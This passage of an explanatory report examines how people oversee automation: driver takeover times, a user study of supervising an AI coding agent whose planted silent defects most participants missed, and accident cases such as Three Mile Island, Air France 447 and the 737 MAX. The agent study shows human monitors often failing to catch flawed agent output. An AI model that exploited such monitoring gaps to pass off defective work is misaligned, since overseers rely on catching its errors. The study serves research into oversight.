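| 25.7 s | Slowest unhurried handover | 804 m |

The slowest driver travelled half a mile before taking over, which is dangerous unless the automation keeps driving properly in the meantime.

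The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give drivers. A few drivers are much slower than the rest, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions happen among these outliers. If a car gave everyone the average time, it would hand over control before many drivers were ready.

A driver who takes over quickly may not take over competently. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define takeover time differently. Some measure the time until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Others measure the time until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time to get physically ready changes little between situations,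 perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex, but the time to a deliberate input changes a lot. In one experiment Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. They had to move their hands the same distance in both, so they presumably spent the extra time working out where the other cars were.

A driver who turns the wheel two degrees has not necessarily understood the road, since people can turn the wrong way. Earlier reviews discussed by Zhang and colleagues judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds' warning to take over successfully, and that ten seconds seems adequate. Both figures are far longer than the 2.72 seconds drivers typically take to act, which suggests that drivers often start steering several seconds before they can steer well. The Southampton researchers thought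 seven seconds too short for an ordinary handover, because drivers under that pressure may swerve or brake harshly.

Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better with some time to spare but worse with far too much, partly because they may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They suggest that cars should predict how long the driver will need in the current traffic and add a margin. That is sensible if the car can make the prediction, but a car in trouble may be unable to estimate how much time it has left.

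Takeover times have been shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. But the people in those cars may have been expecting trouble, and someone who is already suspicious has done part of the task before timing begins.

### Overseeing an AI agent

Someone who supervises an AI agent usually has minutes instead of seconds to respond, so acting in time is much easier, but noticing a failure is still hard. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the check did not catch.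 The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks and traced how far people got in each.

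| Stage that participants reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Nearly everyone checked something, so laziness is not a good explanation for the defects left unfixed. The most common reason for missing a defect was checking only in a general way, for instance by asking the agent to check its own work, without asking what in particular might be wrong. People who recognised a defect usually fixed it. In five cases, people misread evidence that was on the screen.

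Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of those 43 tasks. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who caught a defect took nearly twice as long over the task and spent more of that time not typing. An employer who measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes would miss the reading and thinking that seemed to matter.

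After the agent visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to restore their trust.

That may be true, but this is weak evidence for it. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the 24 from twelve. Some defects were much harder than others (success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks), and different tasks appeared at different points in the sequence. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but such an adjustment can correct for little with only six people. Overall, participants were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and it needs a larger experiment.

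The wider result is more reliable, though it comes from short, low-stakes exercises with planted defects. One participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect. People who approve an agent's work case by case in an ordinary job will see far fewer defects, and the inspector's example suggests that this will make them less suspicious.

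### Ways to keep the watcher ready

Carmakers can use cameras to check whether drivers are watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes a mixed literature in which some studies found that drivers looked away from the road markedly more often when partial automation was on. If a camera gets a driver to put down a phone, the average delay in Zhang and colleagues' data suggests that a car at motorway speed would travel about 40 metres less before the driver takes over. Cameras can also detect closed eyes, and a few experiments found that drivers with their eyes closed needed over a second longer to take over than alert drivers.

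Cameras are much worse at detecting whether someone understands what they are looking at. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and breathing, and none of these reliably distinguished the people who would catch a defect from those who would miss it. Monitoring can therefore establish that a driver is awake and facing forwards, but this doesn't prove that they are ready to take over.

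Alarms help people notice failures. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers responded 0.58 seconds sooner when the car signaled them to take over than when they had to spot the problem themselves. In the few experiments that compared types of alarm, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. But an alarm works only if the machine can detect that it is failing, and in the complacency experiments the dangerous faults were the ones that left the green light on.

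Automatic detectors also raise false alarms. If one replaced our inspector and had the same 80% hit rate, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08% for half of its alarms to be real. A designer who can't achieve that has to choose between an alarm that people learn to ignore and one that misses more faults.

Managers can make faults less rare by planting some. Suppose they add nine test faults to every thousand parts, so that ten in a thousand are faulty. With the original hit and false alarm rates, about one in seven of the inspector's stops would find a fault, instead of one in 63, which gives the inspector a reason to keep acting on suspicion. A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun supports this. People reported more targets when targets were more common, but they also made more false alarms, which is a drawback of planting faults.

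Frequent test faults may not be enough on their own. The people whose computer missed seven faults every ten minutes still overlooked many of them. When they missed one, the gauge reset itself after ten seconds, and they were not told of the miss. Test faults probably work best when the operator is told about every miss. Feedback was among the few things that helped Mackworth's participants. In the coding study, people fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% after seeing their results, although practice may explain some of that improvement.

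Test faults also have to resemble real ones. The pilots Casner studied had rehearsed a few familiar instrument failures, but this practice helped them little with other failures. Slipping a false claim into insurance paperwork is easy, but planting a steering fault in a car on a motorway is too dangerous, so test faults for fast and dangerous systems mostly belong in a simulator.

Shorter watches have the best experimental support against the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which breaks of only 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. An organisation can also rotate its staff, but each person taking over needs time to get a feel for the process, as Bainbridge's operators did, so with very short shifts someone would always be catching up. Rotation also does little about complacency,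 which Parasuraman and colleagues detected after about 20 minutes.

A driver alone in a car cannot rotate with another person, but can take turns with the machine. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one task automated. They found no lasting loss of performance when people took the task back. The participants were young adults at a desk, and they never had to take over in an emergency. Taking turns would still cost little to test on the road, if drivers who bought a car to avoid driving agreed to do it.

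## What have investigations found when operators had to step in?

Operators sometimes face rare and deadly failures that laboratories cannot stage. Investigators can often reconstruct what the machine did and what its operators could see, sometimes to the second.

Accident files mostly omit failures that operators corrected. But before the accidents at Three Mile Island, on Air France 447 and on the Boeing 737 MAX, other operators had faced nearly the same fault and handled it safely. Those earlier cases help show how much the outcomes depended on the operators and how much on their circumstances.

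### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Elish recounts that they accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. Pressure in the circuit had risen, so a relief valve opened. It should have closed moments later, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out through it.

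About two minutes into the accident, the automatic system correctly started pumps that forced emergency water into the reactor. The operators then cut that flow almost to nothing.

The operators' instruments had misled them. A panel light went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. No gauge showed how much water covered the core, so they inferred it from the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. Water was escaping from the top of that tank, so the level there rose while the reactor emptied. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely. More than 100 alarms also went off in the first few minutes. The heat of the pipe beyond the valve should have alerted them that it was open, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and they were used to high readings.

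The operators had far more time than a driver or a pilot. The valve stayed open for two hours and twenty minutes, until a newly arrived supervisor had them close a second valve in the same line. By then the core was badly overheated, and more than a third of it melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Newspapers had already blamed human error, but the commission counted the plant's owner, its suppliers and the nuclear regulator among those who had failed. It named the operators' actions as the main factor that made the accident serious, and attributed those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents.

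One of those incidents strongly supports the commission's explanation. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut the emergency water. After about twenty minutes they realised the valve was open and shut off the line. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so there was much less heat to remove, and it suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company still had not sent them thirteen months after that warning, when the Three Mile Island operators made the same mistake.

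Elish counts the Three Mile Island operators as a moral crumple zone, but they had the means and permission to override the automation. They lacked the information to know when they should. The pumps would probably have kept the core covered if the operators had left them alone.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and the system can recommend a launch to its crew or fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

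The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path met broad criteria for one. The crew saw a symbol for an unknown anti-radiation missile coming towards them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

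A British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited what the crew could learn about other aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held their fire, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

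This crew was formally in the loop and could have refused to fire, but they had almost no basis for refusing. The screen showed only the computer's classification, and the one independent check they could make seemed to confirm it. If the missile had been real, waiting to see what it did could have killed them.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The computer had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer still had a veto in principle but did not realise it was time to use it.

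In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. Designers had made the system largely automatic so that it could cope with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A computer that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board wanted operators to have more control. It added that this would require new software, displays and training, since telling a crew to be more sceptical helps little if they still see the same symbol.

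### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

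The flight computers had detected that their speed readings disagreed and had switched to a different control law, the set of rules for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. The new law lacked the normal law's protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The cockpit display listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message indicated that the speed readings disagreed.

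The pilots worked this out anyway. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said they had lost the speeds. The procedure for this was essentially to set a known nose angle and engine thrust, but neither pilot asked for it. The pilot flying the aircraft pulled the nose up while struggling to keep the wings level, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. The other told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough. Within a minute of the disconnection, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally.

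The speed displays were recovering by then. The left one was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61 seconds. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

Then the warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning depended on readings of the wings' angle, which the computers discarded when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, around the time the warning first stopped.

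French investigators included the pilots' inputs and their failure to recognise the stall in the sequence that led to the crash. To explain these errors, the investigators pointed to the confusing displays and gaps in training. The co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had trained for the loss of speed readings, but only in a scenario that was set shortly after take-off and that they knew was coming.

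The investigators also found that crews in earlier incidents had not followed the airspeed procedure and had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. Another crew might well have ignored the first warnings too. Most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator also had trouble with the airspeed failure.

The earlier crews had survived, often without using the procedure. None of their aircraft had strayed far from its path, so the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators mistakenly believed that the procedure was keeping the risk under control. Air France had started to replace the probes, and finished work on the first aircraft two days before the crash.

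### The trials over Air France 447

French courts spent years considering whether Air France and Airbus had caused the deaths. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but appeal judges sent it to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" between them and the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecutors had asked the trial court to drop the charges. They still appealed so that the case could run its full course, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over* (2026).

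On 21 May 2026, the Paris court of appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The court set out its reasons in *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Airbus had not given pilots a message explaining where the fault came from or introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had kept the loss of airspeed classified as "major", when classifying it as "dangerous" would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. It had also been slow to tell airlines what it knew. Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and made poor use of reports from its crews, who had repeatedly encountered iced probes in 2008 and 2009.

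The accident investigators had raised several of the same problems in 2012, so the courts disagreed less about what the companies had done than about whether a better informed and trained crew would have saved the aircraft. The appeal court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but certainly, relying partly on experts who said that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The aircraft was falling through about that height when the captain came back, and the accident investigators thought it was almost certainly too late by then. The two opinions are hard to reconcile unless the experts meant an earlier moment.

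DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court described the companies as "solely and entirely responsible". The written list of faults supports the narrower conclusion that the companies contributed to the crash, which is enough to reject their argument that only the pilots' errors caused it. The French pilots' union, SNPL (2026), welcomed the verdict. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the verdict contradicted the earlier decisions. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law.

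### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor indicated the wings were at too steep an angle. It used only one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down, pause when the pilot corrected it with the electric trim switches, and push again five seconds later. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual.

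*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the software. Boeing told regulators that a similar system had performed well in the KC-46 military tanker, but the version in the MAX had important differences that nobody told the pilots about.

In its safety analysis, Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a malfunction and, following guidance from the US regulator, assumed they would respond within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The software could move the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so it would move the tail about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and complete the full movement within ten.

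Boeing had also tested the malfunction under unrealistically simple conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that the company's simulations left out the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. The pilots in the two crashes had to identify the problem while the control column was shaking to warn of a stall and their speed and altitude displays disagreed.

The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, which went into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The captain brought the nose back up more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived.

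A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the night before. They did not know about MCAS either, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit, and they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel. In the maintenance log they recorded the instrument disagreements, but not the shaking column or that they had switched off the motor. The engineers therefore did not know how serious the fault was, and the next crew did not know that switching off the motor had worked.

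After the crash, Boeing told airlines about the software and pointed them to the procedure for switching off the motor. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used those switches. But they had left the engines near take-off thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail prevented them from turning the wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and the software pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Hollnagel and Dekker's description of crews adapting to behaviour nobody had explained therefore fits the first crash better than the second.

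Blame moved towards Boeing as these facts came out. After the Lion Air crash, the company had stressed that an existing procedure would have handled the problem, and even after the second crash some American politicians blamed the training of foreign pilots. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US regulator about MCAS. The Ethiopian investigators concluded in their 2022 final report that the software caused the second crash. The American and French agencies agreed that the software was a cause, but complained that the report neglected the crew's performance. The American agency maintained that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered.

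That may be true, but to justify its design, Boeing needed the stronger claim that ordinary crews would reliably recover with all the alarms going off.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, another A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes how the flight computers pitched the aircraft down two minutes later. They had received false readings of the wings' angle to the airflow and were in effect correcting a stall that was not happening.

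The captain pulled back on the stick. The aircraft did not respond immediately, but he soon levelled it after it had lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later the computers put it into a second, less violent dive. The two dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers, many of whom were not wearing seat belts.

Airbus had programmed the computers to ignore brief false readings by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second false reading arrived just as that period ended. The investigators knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours by this family of aircraft.

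The crew was receiving stall and overspeed warnings, although the aircraft was flying normally. They concluded that the warnings were false, flew by hand and landed about an hour later at Learmonth, a coastal airfield. It was midday, so they could check what the aircraft was doing by looking at the horizon, whereas the Air France crew was flying at night in cloud.

The Qantas crew also benefited by accident when, after the second dive, the computers switched to a control law without the stall protection that had pushed the nose down. A similar switch on Air France 447 removed the protection that would have kept its pilots out of a stall. Giving a pilot more control is therefore helpful or dangerous depending on whether the pilot's assessment of the situation is more accurate than the computer's.

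Even this successful crew could not prevent the first dive, which caused most of the injuries. The command came without warning and took effect within a second or two, too fast for anyone to veto. The crew did limit the dive, recognize which instruments to distrust, and bring everyone back alive.

### Failures that operators fix

Most successful interventions never get a report like the one on Qantas 72. PARC/CAST, a joint working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots, tried to correct for this in its 2013 study of automation on the flight deck. It examined accidents, incidents, and notes from observers who had sat in the cockpit on thousands of ordinary flights. Pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of those flights. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. It also found that pilots sometimes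 trust automation too much and are reluctant to intervene.

In 2019, NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook used the 20% figure to estimate how successes compare with failures. Airlines worldwide made about 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016, so nearly 49 million flights would have had a malfunction. There were 388 accidents in that period. If human error contributed to 80% of them, a commonly quoted share, it played a part in about 310. By this estimate, pilots managed some 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

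This helps balance a literature made up of crashes, but it overstates what pilots contribute. Many malfunctions are minor, and an aircraft with a broken radio would usually arrive safely without any special skill from the pilot. Still, by the same numbers, if more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have ended in an accident without the pilots, then pilots prevented more accidents by handling malfunctions than human error helped to cause. That threshold is so low that pilots probably exceed it, although nobody has measured how many of the malfunctions were dangerous.

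The estimate also has weaknesses that observing more flights would not fix. Crews may behave better with an observer behind them. The NASA calculation takes its most important number from the 2013 study, so it does not independently confirm that number. The figures also describe airline pilots, who have years of training and a colleague beside them, so they don't show how often a lone driver or a claims reviewer corrects problems without anyone noticing.

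### What separated the rescues from the failures

The earlier encounters allow a fairer comparison than setting a nuclear plant against an airliner.

| Fault | Operators who came through it | Operators who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve stuck open | Davis-Besse, 1977: reactor at 9% power; found the open valve after about 20 minutes | Three Mile Island, 1979: reactor near full power; line closed after 2 hours 20 minutes |
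| Iced speed sensors | Earlier crews: stayed close to their flight path, often without using the procedure | Air France 447, 2009: climbed steeply and stalled |
| MCAS with a faulty sensor | Lion Air, 28 October 2018: three pilots in the cockpit; switched off the motor | Lion Air, 29 October 2018: two pilots; kept correcting and left the motor on |

The operators who avoided disaster were not obviously more skilled, and some of them made the same mistakes. The Davis-Besse operators also cut the emergency water, and the earlier Airbus crews also neglected the procedure. But they had more room for error, because the reactor was at 9% power and the airliners stayed roughly level while the pilots tried to make sense of their instruments.

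The operators who succeeded did not always understand the fault. The first Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS, but they could switch off the motor that was moving the tail. The operators at Three Mile Island and on Air France 447 would have done better to change less, by leaving the pumps running in the first case and holding the nose and engines steady in the second. An operator who does not understand what is happening can still be effective if they know a simple action that makes most situations safer. The Patriot crew had no such action, because holding fire was safe only if the reported missile was not real. The Ethiopian crew knew which switches to use, but the plane was flying too fast for them to carry out the next step.

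Having more time did not always help operators. Those at Three Mile Island had over two hours but acted on a mistaken understanding of the plant's condition. The Qantas captain had only seconds, but he could see out of the window, which gave him information that did not depend on the faulty unit. The Three Mile Island operators and the Patriot crew mostly had to check the machine against misleading readings.

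A newcomer can bring a different explanation. The supervisor who had the line closed at Three Mile Island had not spent two hours believing that the valve was shut, and the third pilot probably helped the first Lion Air crew. This advantage is less reliable than the others. The Air France captain also came in fresh, but he could not make sense of what he found. The stall had already begun when he arrived, and nobody in the cockpit knew why the warning was going on and off.

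Most of these operators lacked reliable information or a safe first move, and both depended largely on people who were not there. Hardly any lacked permission to act. In every case in the table, someone had met the fault before and survived it, but the lesson did not reach the next operators. The Davis-Besse warning stalled inside the manufacturer, Air France gave too little weight to its crews' reports, and the first Lion Air crew left the switches out of the log.

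## What authority do aircraft captains and ship's masters still have?

Aircraft captains and ship's masters have more permission to act than almost anyone else who works with automation, because the law puts one person in charge of the whole craft and forbids most other people, including shipowners, to overrule that person on safety. But permission is only one part of real authority, and these laws don't stop a flight computer from overriding a captain.

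### What the law gives them

US aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3) make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft's operation and give that pilot final authority over it. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can ask for a written report afterwards.

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets the international equivalent in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention. The pilot in command is responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain remains responsible while a co-pilot or an autopilot flies. The captain may depart from the rules when safety makes this absolutely necessary.

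Captains can also refuse to fly. A US airline flight cannot leave until the captain and a dispatcher on the ground have both signed its release, so either can stop the flight. They may sign only if both believe the flight will be safe.

A ship's master has legal command of the vessel, and the main threat to the master's judgement has traditionally been commercial pressure. Regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, therefore bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company and anyone else from restricting a decision that the master thinks necessary for safety of life or the marine environment. If a charterer wants its cargo moved before a storm passes, the master may keep the ship in port. Section 5.2 of the ISM Code, the international rules on how shipping companies manage safety, requires the company's own procedures to state that the master has "overriding authority"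 on safety and pollution and may ask the company for help.

Captains and masters have strong formal powers, although a master who keeps a ship in port may still worry about the next contract. These powers all let them overrule other people. In an emergency, a pilot may break a rule about altitude, but a limit in the aircraft's software still applies.

### Flight envelope limits

Since the A320, Airbus has built hard limits into its airliners to keep them within their flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which they can fly safely. While the computers are working normally, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side cannot bank beyond 67 degrees. A pilot who pulls it fully back cannot stall the wings or, with the flaps retracted, load the airframe beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity.

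Boeing has traditionally let pilots override the aircraft's built-in limits. On its 777, the control wheel starts to resist at about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who turns it hard enough can bank further. The column also becomes harder to pull back as the aircraft nears a stall.

Hard limits help a pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the wings' best climb without having to feel for the stall. Soft limits help when the only way to avoid a crash is to risk damaging the aircraft. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at around five times the force of gravity, twice what an Airbus would allow. They damaged the tail but landed safely. However, a hard limit on bank might have prevented the roll that began the dive.

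Hard limits are most dangerous when the computer miscalculates how close the aircraft is to them. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the wings' angle to the airflow froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers relied on the two matching readings and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the captain could hold it level only by keeping the stick well back. After consulting the airline's engineers, the crew switched off one of the air data units, which removed the protection. A month later, Europe's aviation regulator warned that, in the worst case, even holding the stick fully back would not stop such a descent, and told crews to switch off two of the units if it happened.

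The Lufthansa pilots had final authority over the aircraft, but they exercised it through a switch on an overhead panel, and they needed help to find the right one. The Qantas crew in 2008 escaped the same kind of protection by luck. Boeing's softer approach did not always leave pilots better off either, since pulling the column on the 737 MAX no longer stopped the automatic trim as it had on earlier 737s. Pilots can accept a hard limit if they know a quick way to remove it.

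### Why pilots must obey the collision-avoidance system

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were on a collision course at the same altitude above Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, noticed 43 seconds before they would meet and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots spoken instructions to climb or descend. Seven seconds after the controller's call, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

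Either instruction could have worked alone. The controller's would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. But the two TCAS units coordinate to give the crews opposite instructions, which are safe only if neither crew does the reverse of its own. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio call about theirs. His radar picture was also several seconds old at times, while TCAS updates about once a second.

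German investigators reported in 2004 that the rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO had already changed them in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

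This leaves the captain very little discretion, and for good reason. The Boeing's captain needed to predict what the other captain would do, which was impossible if each was free to choose between the controller's instructions and those of the collision-avoidance system. Since 2009, Airbus has gone further by offering an autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself, though the pilots can disconnect it.

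### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland is meant for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. Once activated, it picks an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself. Any pilot who is able to fly can turn it off.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to the Denver area with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland activated itself because the cabin pressure had fallen too low. Both pilots were conscious, although the system sent an automated radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news stories repeated this. The pilots chose to leave the system on and monitor it because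 of the mountains, the weather and their uncertainty about what else might go wrong, and it landed them safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport.

The pilots may well have been right not to take over, since people short of oxygen are bad at judging their own condition and the aircraft was doing what they needed. They were also exercising authority, because they could have taken over and chose not to. An observer on the ground would have struggled to tell this from a case in which nobody could fly, which is what the radio message wrongly indicated.

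### Asleep on the bridge of the NCL Salten

Ships' officers face a different problem from pilots. The equipment on a modern bridge doesn't stop them from turning the ship, but it requires so little work that one person can keep watch alone for hours.

At 5:06 a.m. on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore near Trondheim, Norway, at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. Schuler (2025) reports in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* that the second officer, who was alone on watch, admitted he had fallen asleep. The automation did not have to fail for this to happen, because the ship kept going with no one controlling it.

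Ships carry a bridge watch alarm to prevent this. If nobody on the bridge responds for a set period, between three and twelve minutes under international standards, the alarm flashes a light, then sounds on the bridge, and then alerts the master or another officer. The alarm on the NCL Salten was off because the captain had not switched it on when the ship left port. He took its key with him when he went off watch at midnight, so the second officer could not have switched it on.

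The captain of the ship that ran aground at Byneset in Trondheim pleaded guilty. His lawyer told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the captain was not directly involved, because his watch had ended five hours earlier, but that as captain he had overall responsibility for the ship and its crew (*Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim*, 2026). The captain told the court that a problem with the ship's cargo and draught had distracted him, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. On 21 August 2026, Sunnmøre District Court gave him a suspended sentence of 30 days in prison, while prosecutors had asked for 45 days.

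The court punished the captain for specific failures, although the lawyer's account makes it sound as if he was punished for holding his office. According to the judgment quoted in *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga* (Levold, 2026), leaving the alarm off and also removing the key was an indefensible departure from safe navigation. The judges found that he had been inattentive when he should have been checking his equipment, but they did not find him deliberately careless or indifferent. He could easily have avoided these failures, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone.

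The alarm might not have prevented the grounding. The defence argued that the ship could have run aground anyway because of its speed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. At 16 knots the ship would cover 1.5 kilometres in three minutes and nearly 6 kilometres in twelve. If the officer dozed off just before the ship reached the shore, the alarm might have come too late, but if he had been asleep for half an hour, it would almost certainly have woken somebody.

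Prosecutors also charged the second officer, who denied criminal negligence. His trial was expected in the autumn of 2026. He was formally in charge of the watch and had every control he needed, except that he could not turn on the device that would have woken him.

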